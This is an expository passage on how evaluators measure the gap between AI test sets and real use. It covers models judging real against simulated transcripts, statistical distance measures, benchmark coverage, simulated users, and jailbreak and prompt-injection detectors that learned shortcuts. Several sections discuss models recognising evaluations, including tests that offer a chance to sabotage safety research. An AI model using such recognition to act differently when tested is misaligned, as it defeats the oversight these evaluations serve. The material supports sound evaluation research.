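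The order of the two transcripts can matter as much as their content. Menon, working in a mentorship scheme called the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as judges, using a small sample of ten simulated transcripts and ten from WildChat. Both models judged the simulated transcript to be the real one more often when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5.

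The usual precaution is to run every pair in both orders and average the results, but this only partly corrects for a judge's preference for one position. A judge that always calls the second transcript real has a win rate of 100% in one order and 0% in the other, so the average is 50%, the same as if the tests were indistinguishable from real use. In general, if the win rates in the two orders differ by $d$ points, their average is at least $d/2$. Sonnet 4.5's preference for the second transcript would produce an average win rate of 15% to 22% even if it made no other mistakes.

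Sonnet 4.5's actual averages were higher, at 28% to 45%. Opus 4.5 took the simulated transcript for the real one in 4.4% to 7% of pairs. Menon then had the same judges rate each transcript on its own, from 0 for definitely synthetic to 10 for definitely real. No simulated transcript got a higher average rating than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. So the judges separated the 20 transcripts perfectly when rating them one at a time, but made mistakes when comparing two. Menon observes that they became less certain when a second transcript was present. The order in which the two transcripts appeared explains at least half of Opus 4.5's mistakes but may explain less than half of Sonnet 4.5's.

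It isn't clear which of these settings better reflects what a model would detect during a test. The separate ratings are better here for estimating how far apart two sets are, because the more accurate judge gives the tighter lower bound. An evaluator who uses pairs should also report how often the judge's answer changes when the order is reversed. When the two answers differ, *SWE-WhatIf* uses the one in which the judge was more confident.

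Ahlqvist and colleagues found that placing the system prompt before the conversation instead of after it changed the win rates, most of all for Claude Opus 4.7. Win rates also don't always rank tests consistently. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, ordinary Petri transcripts won 15.8% of comparisons with real ones, and transcripts from a version that runs the model inside real coding software won 13.6%. But the second version won 59.2% of direct comparisons between the two. The small gap between 15.8% and 13.6% could be noise, but the same reversal occurred on individual tasks in 13 of 250 cases.

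A win rate also needs a baseline, since a real transcript won't score exactly 50% against a small set of other real transcripts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) simulates continuations of real coding sessions and has a judge compare them with 30 other real sessions. It then subtracts the original session's win rate from its continuation's to isolate what the simulation changed, just as comparing two weeks of traffic isolates ordinary drift.

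### The UK AI Security Institute's coding comparison

A prominent result in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these low win rates. The researchers used a language model to summarise the task in each of AISI's own logged sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then ran those tasks through an improved version of Petri, with a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code's. They showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from an evaluation.

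Most of the models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the researchers asked about one transcript at a time, the models answered "evaluation" about equally often for real and simulated sessions.

This suggests only that, on routine coding tasks from one organisation, the Claude models of late 2025 could no longer reliably tell the simulated environment from real use, at least when their instructions named no particular cues. The comparison didn't include GPT-5. The result doesn't show that the two sets of transcripts had the same distribution, and an accuracy of 62% would imply a total variation distance of at least 0.13.

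The style of the replies also complicates the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies in all the real sessions, while each judge wrote those in its own simulated sessions. This could have made the test transcripts easier for Opus 4.5 to spot, because another model wrote the real ones, or harder, because Li and colleagues found that Opus 4.5's transcripts looked the most real.

The result also does not extend to the tests the Institute built the system for, in which a model gets the chance to sabotage safety research. The models still identified those transcripts as evaluations, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish recognition caused by the environment, such as implausible tool results, from recognition caused by the task. Better simulation can reduce recognition caused by the environment, but recognition caused by the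 task may be unavoidable for dangerous tasks that hardly ever occur in real traffic.

Newer models are better at telling tests from real traffic, even on routine tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, simulated the rest, and asked the tested model to compare the result with the original. Even with the better of two methods for making the simulation more realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the simulated session for the real one less than 20% of the time.

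The users, the simulation and the questions all differed from the Institute's, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure progress between models. Matching the tasks also seems to help the judge, because any remaining difference between the two transcripts must come from the simulation. When the researchers instead compared each simulated session with all 50 real ones, Opus 4.8's win rate for the better method was 29%. Accuracy on matched pairs can therefore exceed the AUROC, and the bound on total variation distance doesn't apply to that accuracy.

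### Why a trained classifier can succeed where a prompted judge fails

People and trained classifiers can differ widely in how well they distinguish real users from simulated ones, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared coding sessions with real and simulated users and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple linear classifier separated the two with an accuracy of 91% to 99.6%, depending on the simulator. For each simulator, the researchers trained the classifier on 80% of a set of 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated examples.

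The two figures aren't directly comparable because the simulators and the data were different. But *SWE-WhatIf* later found a flaw in the SWE-Together simulator that could explain why human judges had trouble telling it from a real user. The simulator's replies tended to be passive throughout a session. Real users are sometimes passive too, so passivity in a single pair is weak evidence, but a classifier trained on thousands of sessions could learn how much more often the simulator is passive.

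A prompted judge, human or machine, doesn't know how often each feature appears in test prompts and in real ones. Suppose 95% of test prompts end with a full stop and 60% of real ones do. A trained classifier can learn the rule "full stop means test", which alone gives a balanced accuracy of 0.675. A judge that has never seen either collection has no reason to treat a full stop as evidence. The trained classifier's advantage grows when there are many such cues.

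The evaluator can list the cues in the judge's instructions only if they already know them. Gul and colleagues avoided prompted judges for this reason when measuring how natural a simulated user sounds. Real users are recognisable partly by their phrasing, their pace and how they follow up, and much of that may be impossible to write down as instructions. Gul and colleagues instead trained a small language model on a few thousand conversations. When they had GPT-5.6 Sol play the user, only 10.2% of its conversations passed as human with at least one of three detectors, two of which they had trained themselves.

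A language model judge's assumptions about real use can also be wrong for a particular product. If it treats brevity and informality as signs of real use, it will do worse than chance on a product whose traffic consists of long requests generated by other software. A trained classifier learns the difference from labeled prompts instead of relying on such assumptions.

A prompted judge near chance is also poor evidence that results will transfer because it decides whether each prompt looks real, and every prompt in a badly balanced test set can look real. In the earlier example, detailed bug reports made up 90% of the test set and 20% of traffic. A judge might rate detailed reports and one-line complaints as equally believable, since real users send both, and so do no better than guessing. The total variation distance would still be 0.7, and a model's score could fall by 21 points. Detecting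 the wrong mix requires a sample of traffic, which a trained classifier learns from but a prompted judge is usually not given.

Prompted judges have an advantage when the test set is small. Forty agent tasks are too few to train a good classifier, but a language model can sort them without any training examples. If it succeeds, its balanced accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, just as a trained classifier's would. If the test set has been published, however, the model may have seen the tasks during training and recognise them individually. Its accuracy would then partly reflect memory, and the evaluator should repeat the comparison with unpublished tasks written in the same way.

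## Measuring representativeness and coverage, and what benchmarks leave out

A classifier may separate a test set from real traffic because the test set omits some kinds of request that users make, has too many of others, includes requests nobody makes, or words ordinary requests differently. The classifier's accuracy does not distinguish between these causes, and the remedies differ. Missing kinds of request need new prompts, over-sampled ones can be reweighted, and unusual wording may need no correction.

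Suppose an assistant's traffic consists of four kinds of request, and four evaluators build test sets with these shares:

| Kind of request | Traffic | "Omits" | "Over-samples" | "Adds" | "Rewords" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 30% | 30% | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Writing | 30% | 30% | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Programming | 20% | 40% | 40% | 16% | 20% |
| Reviewing work | 20% | 0% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
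| Exam puzzles | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

In "Rewords", one in five prompts of each kind ends with an instruction to answer with a single letter, which no real user writes. The prompts are otherwise like real ones. All four test sets have a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 from traffic, so the best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.6 on each.

### Measures that show what kind of difference it is

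*Coverage* is the share of traffic that belongs to categories of use found in the test set. It is 80% for "Omits" and 100% for the others. Some researchers count categories instead of traffic, which would give "Omits" three out of four, or 75%. Under either definition, one test prompt is enough to cover a category, so a test set can have full coverage and still have the wrong proportions. *Representativeness* also requires the proportions to match those in the traffic.

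Precision and recall separate what a test set adds from what it lacks. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of kind $k$ in the test set and in traffic. Sajjadi and colleagues, who proposed these measures in 2018 to judge image generators, define them for every positive number $\lambda$:

$$\text{precision}(\lambda) = \sum_k \min(\lambda q_k,\ p_k), \qquad \text{recall}(\lambda) = \sum_k \min(q_k,\ p_k/\lambda).$$

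At $\lambda = 1$, precision and recall both equal $1 - \text{TV}$, which is 0.8 for all four test sets if wording counts as well as kind. Precision rises to the share of test prompts whose kind occurs in traffic as $\lambda$ grows, and recall rises to the coverage as $\lambda$ shrinks towards 0. The classifier's accuracy therefore corresponds to one point on a curve, and the two ends of the curve show whether the test set has extra material or gaps.

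The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) also has a direction:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The divergence is large when the test set has too little of something common in traffic. Swapping the two distributions makes it large when the test set has too much of something rare in traffic. One missing category makes the divergence infinite, so researchers usually add a small amount to every share first, and the result then depends on how much they add.

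The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JS) avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = (p + q)/2$:

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m).$$

With natural logarithms it runs from 0 to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and it limits TV on both sides:

$$\text{JS}/\ln 2 \ \le\ \text{TV} \ \le\ \sqrt{2\,\text{JS}}.$$

Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1, and others report the square root, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

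All these measures need categories. *MAUVE*, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text, creates them automatically. It computes an embedding of every text, pools the two collections, groups the embeddings into clusters, and takes $p$ and $q$ to be each collection's shares of the clusters. It then forms mixtures $r_\lambda = \lambda p + (1 - \lambda) q$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and plots the points

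$$\big(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(p \| r_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\text{KL}(q \| r_\lambda)}\big),$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve. It is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for very different ones.

For the four test sets, with the kinds of request serving as clusters, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | "Omits" | "Over-samples" | "Adds" | "Rewords" |
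|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (highest recall) | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest precision | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| KL from traffic to test set, $\text{KL}(q \| p)$ | infinite | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0 |
| KL from test set to traffic, $\text{KL}(p \| q)$ | 0.28 | 0.12 | infinite | 0 |
| JS | 0.086 | 0.027 | 0.075 | 0 |
| MAUVE | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1 |

JS is about three times as high for "Omits" as for "Over-samples", although a classifier separates both from traffic equally well. But JS and MAUVE barely distinguish "Omits" from "Adds", because each combines the two directions into one number. An evaluator who wants to know what to fix should report precision and recall, or both KL figures.

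None of the measures detects a difference for "Rewords", because the categories ignore wording. If a classifier can tell test prompts from real traffic even though the category shares match, the difference lies within the categories. Training a separate classifier on each category would then show which ones differ.

### A precedent from randomised trials

Researchers who run randomised trials have a similar problem. A trial shows whether a programme worked for the people or schools that took part, but a government wants to know whether it would work for everyone else. Stuart, Cole and colleagues (2010), in *The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results*, proposed fitting a model that predicts from a school's characteristics whether it is in the trial, just as the classifier predicts whether a prompt comes from the test or from real traffic. The predicted probability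 is the school's *propensity score*.

They applied it to a trial of a behaviour programme in 37 Maryland elementary schools, which they compared with 680 others in the state on 14 characteristics, such as enrolment and test scores. The trial schools' average propensity score was 0.73 standard deviations higher. By a rule of thumb from observational research, any difference above 0.25 is large. However, when the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 37 schools, the typical difference was about 0.5, so even a random sample would usually have exceeded that threshold. Only three samples reached 0.73. Random samples look different because the model is scoring the same schools it was fitted to. Using held-out data avoids this error.

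Stuart and colleagues then weighted the trial's control schools, which hadn't received the programme, to resemble the state, and compared their later results with the state's. The two matched closely for third-grade reading, third-grade maths and suspensions, but not for fifth-grade test scores. The researchers suspect that schools with discipline problems were more likely to volunteer, a difference that their data didn't record and that would affect older pupils more. So the same sample, with the same separability, was a good guide to some outcomes but not others. *Assessing the Generalizability of Randomized Trial Results to Target Populations* weighted the trial of this programme to match Maryland and estimated effects similar to those in the trial.

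Tipton (2014), in *How Generalizable Is Your Experiment?*, condensed the comparison into a *generalizability index* between 0 and 1. The method sorts the propensity scores into bins. If $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of the sample and of the population in bin $j$, the index is

$$B = \sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j} = \sqrt{\theta\tau}\,\sum_j \sqrt{p'_j q'_j}.$$

In the second form, $\theta$ is the share of the population that overlaps with the sample, $\tau$ is the share of the sample that overlaps with the population, and $p'_j$ and $q'_j$ are the shares within the overlap. So $\theta$ is the same quantity as coverage, and $\tau$ is the same quantity as the highest precision.

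*The Generalizer* (Tipton, 2021) divides values of the generalisability index into three bands. Above 0.90, the sample resembles the population about as closely as a random sample of the same size would, and its results apply to the population without adjustment. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the results need reweighting, which can make estimates much less precise. In two invented samples of 40 schools, reweighting raised the standard error by 2% when the sample's mix of schools was close to the population's and by 64% when it was very different. Below 0.50, researchers shouldn't generalise from the sample at all.

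An evaluator can't adopt these bands for prompts as they are. "Omits" has an index of 0.88, which falls in the band for reweighting, but reweighting can't make up for its lack of reviewing requests. Tipton makes the same point about empty categories, so evaluators need to check coverage separately before they read the index.

The top band is also too lenient for a large test set. An index of 0.90 allows a TV of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$, or 0.44. If a model's scores vary by 30 points across kinds of prompt, a difference in mix that large could shift its average by up to 13 points. Lu and Chen (2025), in *How to Measure the Generalizability of Clinical Trials*, simulated random samples of patients and got an average index of 0.909 with 20 patients but 0.997 with 1,000, so an index of 0.90 with 1,000 prompts would be far below what random sampling produces.

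Lu and Chen also rate trials by the model's AUROC, and call any value below 0.7 "outstanding". They borrowed the cut-offs from a scale for how well a regression separates two groups, so the label doesn't measure the size of the error. Even if no classifier could beat an AUROC of 0.7, the total variation distance (TV) would be between 0.23 and 0.40, enough to shift the average score by 7 to 12 points when scores span 30 points.

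The variables in the model matter more than the bands. If a programme's effect were the same for everyone, any sample would do, so Tipton wants variables that explain why the effect varies. Tipton's invented example is a programme that raises left-handed children's results by 90 points and lowers right-handed children's by 10. If 10% of children are left-handed, the average effect is zero. In a trial with only right-handed children, the average effect would be −10, however well the sample matched the population on income and region.

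In principle, then, the index should include only variables related to the effect. But researchers seldom know which variables these are, because trials are usually too small to show it, so Tipton advises including more to be safe. This can cause false alarms, since an irrelevant variable can lower the index. Stuart and colleagues note that a propensity model weights each characteristic by how well it predicts trial membership, not by how much it changes the effect. A classifier trained on prompts has the same defect, so it can give heavy weight to features that barely affect evaluation results.

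### What existing benchmarks leave out

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared common uses of AI with the benchmarks that developers report. They used Anthropic data that matched over four million Claude prompts to occupational tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks made up just over half of all use, and Miller and Tang assigned each by hand to one or more of six capabilities. They then looked for benchmarks of each capability among about 20 that developers commonly report, and searched more widely where they found none.

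| Capability | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Closest benchmark they found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating content | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena's creative-writing section |
| Summarising | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Retrieving information | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can have several capabilities. Part of the very large apparent gap in benchmarks for reviewing work comes from the method. Miller and Tang gave each task every capability that applied, but matched each benchmark only to the one it most directly tests. For example, correcting errors in existing software counts as both technical assistance and reviewing work when users ask for it, but SWE-bench Verified, which consists of such corrections, counts only as technical assistance. There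 still seems to be a gap for requests such as checking an email's tone, though its size is unclear. The comparison also covers only content. Miller and Tang list models' published benchmark scores but have no scores from real use to compare them with.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They used GPT-5 to match each task in a sample of 10,288 to fields of work and to skills in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Two people checked 90 of these matches, and agreement was about 90%.

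They calculate coverage as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of taxonomy entries that at least one task matches}}{\text{number of entries in the taxonomy}},$$

and find that the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of fields and 85.4% of skills. All their percentages for fields are multiples of 1/23, and O\*NET has 23 broad job families, so 56.5% evidently means 13 families out of 23. A large benchmark need not cover much. GDPval's 220 tasks cover 11 families, while the 2,294 in the original SWE-bench cover three.

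The benchmarks' mix of fields is much less representative than their coverage suggests. Legal work received 0.3% of the matches and management 1.4%, although the researchers class 70% of legal tasks and 88% of management tasks as digital. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, computing and mathematics received 8,622 matches. That is 45% of the total, while the researchers put the field at 7.6% of US employment, so the TV between the benchmarks' mix and the job market's is at least 0.37. The article's headline claim that benchmarks ignore 92% of the labour market is overstated, because more than half of the matches are to other fields.

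A field's share of employment can differ from its share of AI traffic, however. The Decoder also cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development made up nearly half of agents' tool calls through its public interface. By that measure, 45% is about right. Tool calls probably exaggerate programming, since one coding task can involve hundreds of them, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the reference population. Someone deciding which agents to build next has reason to compare benchmarks with jobs, but whether benchmark results transfer to an existing product depends on that product's traffic.

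Like Miller and Tang's comparison, this one measures content and doesn't show that agents score differently on real work. One of its results does hint that content affects scores. In the benchmark runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents' success rates fell sharply as tasks involved more steps, even in software engineering. A benchmark that covers the right fields but whose tasks have fewer steps than real jobs would therefore probably overstate performance.

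### How far simulated users are from real ones

Clustering can also compare how people behave in a conversation, which no taxonomy of tasks records. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* used it to compare real users with 24 language models that play the user. The researchers took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, had a language model extract what each user wanted, and gave that goal to every simulator. Another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers embedded these descriptions, grouped them into 500 clusters, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the real and simulated users' distributions across the clusters.

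| Compared with real users | JS, coding | JS, writing | Classifier accuracy, coding | Classifier accuracy, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.25 | 0.47 | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 95% | 97% |
| UserLM-8b | 0.35 | 0.41 | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 99% | 99.6% |

Accuracy is above 90% for every simulator, so it leaves little room to tell a fair imitation from a poor one. JS ranges from about a third of its maximum to nearly all of it. The two measures can even disagree about the order. On coding, the classifier found UserLM-8b the hardest to separate from real users, although its JS was higher than Gemini's. (UserLM-8b is a small model trained to imitate users, and its training data included WildChat, which may flatter its results.)

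The clusters also show what the simulators get wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the researchers looked at the words typical of clusters where either real users or Gemini predominated. Gemini produced too few terse messages and blunt commands, a failure of recall, and too many greetings, thanks and expressions of enthusiasm, a failure of precision. Randomly choosing between Gemini and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the JS on coding only from 0.25 to 0.23, presumably because the two models write in many of the same ways.

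To check that the clusters were meaningful, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and asked which was the odd one out. The participants picked correctly 87% of the time. The study didn't measure whether assistants score differently with simulated users than with real ones, so it too shows only a difference in content.

### How the choice of categories creates or hides a gap

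Merging categories never increases TV or JS. In the invented example, programming and reviewing together make up 40% of traffic and 40% of "Omits". A taxonomy that put both under "technical work" would give "Omits" full coverage and a TV of 0, even though "Omits" contains no reviewing requests.

Real benchmarks have this problem too. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports model performance for each occupation its tasks represent. Economists count as represented, with an average score of 0.88, but the tasks cover only two of the ten work activities relevant to that job. For public relations specialists, they cover one of seven. A reader who saw only the list of occupations would not know that the tasks leave out most of the activities in these two jobs.

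Comparing cluster shares can understate the difference between two sets of prompts, even with hundreds of clusters. GPT-5.4's JS of 0.25 on coding means the TV between its cluster shares and those of real users is at most 0.70. But a classifier trained on the same embeddings, before clustering, was right 95% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.89, so sorting the descriptions into 500 clusters discarded part of the difference.

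The choice of what to cluster matters at least as much. When the researchers clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, Claude Haiku 4.5's JS on coding fell from 0.43 to 0.04, close to the figure for other real users. Clusters based on the raw text mostly reflected topic, and the topics matched by design because each simulator had received a real user's goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's JS on coding was 0.20 when the descriptions covered only how users gave background, and 0.55 when they covered only communication style.

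Very fine categories create the opposite error. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 equally common kinds of request. Even a random sample of 500 prompts from that traffic will contain only about 39% of the kinds. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for an equally large random sample of traffic. The comparison of real users with other real users provides such a baseline for JS.

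However many categories there are, they have to separate prompts by differences that affect the score. A taxonomy based on topic would put SWE-bench's bug reports and developers' one-line complaints together under fixing bugs and show no gap, but Kim and colleagues found a very large gap when they counted sparse requests.

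## Finding which differences matter to the score

Counting sparse requests shows a large difference between SWE-bench and developers' messages, but not whether that difference changes a model's score. To test that, the evaluator first works out which features the classifier uses to separate test prompts from real traffic. They then prepare two versions of the same prompts, one with a given feature and one without it, keeping the task and grading the same. Finally, they run the model on both versions and compare the scores.

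Suppose a feature occurs in a share $p$ of test prompts and a share $q$ of traffic, and its presence raises the average score by $d$. Then

$$\text{contribution to the score gap} \approx (p - q) \times d, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy from this feature alone} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p - q|.$$

The classifier's accuracy depends only on $p - q$, so it can't be used to estimate $d$, which has to come from the experiment. The first formula assumes the feature has the same average effect on test prompts and on traffic.

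### Ordinary datasets are easy to tell apart

High accuracy is weak evidence of a problem, because classifiers can separate most collections of data, even ones built to sample the same thing. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections used in object recognition research. It named the right collection for 39% of new images, when guessing would give 8%. Controlling for subject matter didn't remove the differences. When the researchers cropped photographs from five collections to show only a car, a classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

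Torralba and Efros also trained models to recognise cars in one collection and tested them on others. The average score fell from 53.4 out of 100 on a model's own collection to 27.5 on the others. The model trained on PASCAL VOC lost 7% of its score, while the one trained on Caltech-101 lost 73%. When the task was to recognise people, the model trained on ImageNet did better on the other collections than on its own, probably because some of them have easier pictures. So a classifier could tell these collections apart, but the effect on scores ranged from a large loss to a gain.

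Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections, partly in response. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with six of them, three at a time. A neural network was right more than 62% of the time for all 20 combinations and more than 80% for 16 of them, when guessing would give 33%. On one combination (YFCC, CC and DataComp), the network scored 84.7%, while twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection, and accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 33%.

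*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a small language model could also tell apart collections of web text used to train larger models, with consistently high accuracy and much better than people could. These collections all come from the web and differ mainly in how their makers filtered it. A test set that a few specialists wrote for a purpose will nearly always differ more from what users type than these collections differ from each other.

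### Working out what the classifier uses

One method is to remove everything from the data except one kind of information, retrain the classifier, and see how accurate it still is. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, did this for YFCC, CC and DataComp:

| What was left of each image | Accuracy (guessing gives 33%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
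| A one-sentence description in words | 63.8% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

An evaluator can do the same with prompts by replacing each one with a topic label, keeping only its length and punctuation, or having a language model rewrite every prompt from both sources in one plain style. If the classifier's accuracy stays high after the rewriting, the two sources differ in content as well as in style.

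These figures show how well a classifier could do with each kind of information, not necessarily which kinds the original classifier relied on. The same information can also appear in several forms, so removing one form may barely change the accuracy. In the table, a classifier reaches 73% accuracy from outlines alone, but removing the outlines from a full image might barely lower its accuracy because many other cues remain.

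Removal tests also cover only the cues that somebody thought to remove. Liu and He suspected that their network was using technical traces such as compression, so they blurred the images, added noise, distorted the colours and lowered the resolution. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%, and they concluded that the network was using more than such traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring*, found a trace that most of these changes leave in place. The collections' images had different original sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint marks.

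Saleknia and Sabokrou's investigation is a good model for studying prompts because it started from the classifier's mistakes. Most of the misclassified images had sizes that were common in more than one collection. To test whether size was the cue, the researchers generated meaningless textures and gave them to classifiers trained on real images. The classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, where small images are common. They assigned 49% to 57% of the 640-pixel textures to CC, which has many images of about that size. When the researchers shrank every image further before enlarging it to the standard size, which blurs traces of the original size, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

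Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and argue that differences in content largely vanish once differences in image size are removed. They grouped the images by content without using the source labels, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. This is limited evidence for their claim, because clustering finds the largest groupings in the data, such as animals and buildings, and two collections can have different shares of each without forming separate clusters. A simple classifier trained on the same content features was right 67% of the time. Using the one-sentence descriptions in the table, which reveal almost nothing about an image's size, gave 64%. The collections seem to differ in both size and content.

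A quicker way to find candidate cues is to read the prompts that the classifier is most confident about. Torralba and Efros looked at the car images that their classifier placed most confidently and saw that Caltech-101 favoured side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view in LabelMe. They also looked at borderline images, which show how one collection can resemble another. Confident mistakes are useful too, because a real request that the classifier confidently labels as a test prompt may share the test set's layout but not its content. However, the most confident cases tend to show the strongest cues, so a weaker cue that affects half the prompts may not appear among them.

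An evaluator can also give a language model samples from both sources and ask it to describe the difference. Zeng and colleagues had one model caption each image and used other tools to summarise the captions. According to the summaries, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has many digital graphics.

Such a description is a guess until someone counts how often the feature appears in each set. Six of the volunteers in Liu and He's study named people as a sign of YFCC, but all three collections contain pictures of people, so the cue identifies few images reliably. To check a description of prompts, the evaluator can ask a labeller who doesn't know where the held-out prompts came from to mark which ones have the feature. The shares of marked prompts in the two sets are $p$ and $q$, and the formula gives the accuracy that the feature could explain.

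### Attack detectors that learned where a prompt came from

Sometimes the model under evaluation relies on the same cues as the classifier, which makes its test score too high. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, studied detectors for malicious prompts. Such prompts include jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. Fomin combined 18 public collections, totaling 105,000 prompts, and trained linear probes to detect the malicious ones.

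The detector built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. When Fomin held out each collection in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For detectors built on four different language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The held-out AUROC is the better guide to real use, because traffic is also a source the detector hasn't seen.

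One likely reason is that many of the collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector that recognises the collection gets the answer for free. Recognising it is easy, since another classifier named the right collection 96.6% of the time. To find features that depend on particular collections, Fomin retrained the detector without each collection in turn and calculated how much of a feature's weight survived in the worst case:

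$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full detector and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when collection $i$ is missing. A value near 1 means that the feature is useful whichever collections are present. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% fell to half their weight or less for Llama and 44% for a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and other choices gave between 14% and 56%.

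Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector did not confirm that they inflate the scores, although they look like the cause. AUROC changed by only 0.1 points because the detector relied on other features instead, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. Erasing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the collections made detection slightly worse on average. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one collection and lowered it by 34 on another, so some of the information that identifies a collection also seems to help identify an attack.

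The drops also varied in size. Six collections had official test sets, and detector accuracy was lower in the left-out condition than on those sets by 1.2 points for one collection and 25.4 for another. A classifier could recognise the collections almost perfectly, so an evaluator could not have used its overall accuracy to decide which detector scores to distrust.

### Changing the request and keeping the task

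The most complete experiment on prompts is the RealSWE comparison by Kim and colleagues. Their real requests came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding-agent sessions recorded by a tool that developers install. By September 2026, the collection held more than 229,000 prompts from over 700 public code repositories. The developers work on open-source code and agreed to be logged, so people working on private company code may write differently.

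Kim and colleagues started with 1,589 opening requests for new code or debugging and discarded 871, mostly because a program had written them. The discarded requests included 523 plans that Claude Code had drafted and passed on as if the user had typed them. Discarding machine-written requests was right for studying how people write, but a deployed agent receives them too, so an evaluator who wants a sample of all traffic should keep them.

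Of the remaining 718 requests, 87% were casual in tone, while 94% of SWE-bench problems were formal. A classifier that used only tone would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 0.90, almost the same as one that used only sparseness, so you can't tell from the accuracy which of the two to worry about.

To find which differences affected the score, the researchers sorted the sentences of each SWE-bench problem by the kind of information they carried. A bug report could contain the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, details of the computing environment and additional information. A feature request could contain the request, its motivation and additional information. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite the text in the style of the real requests and removed one kind of information at a time. Every version kept the same code, automatic tests and reference fix.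 A second language model checked that the rewriting had preserved the meaning, and the researchers compared its judgments with those of human judges on a sample.

The table combines their counts with the average effects on four models. The accuracies follow from the counts.

| Feature of the request | Share of real requests | Share of SWE-bench | Balanced accuracy from it alone | Change in solve rate when removed |
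|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | 13% or less | 94% | 0.90 | 0.0 (bug fixes), −1.8 (feature requests) |
| Environment details (bug fixes) | 3% | 26% | 0.61 | +0.7 |
| Steps to reproduce (bug fixes) | 9% | 67% | 0.79 | −0.7 |
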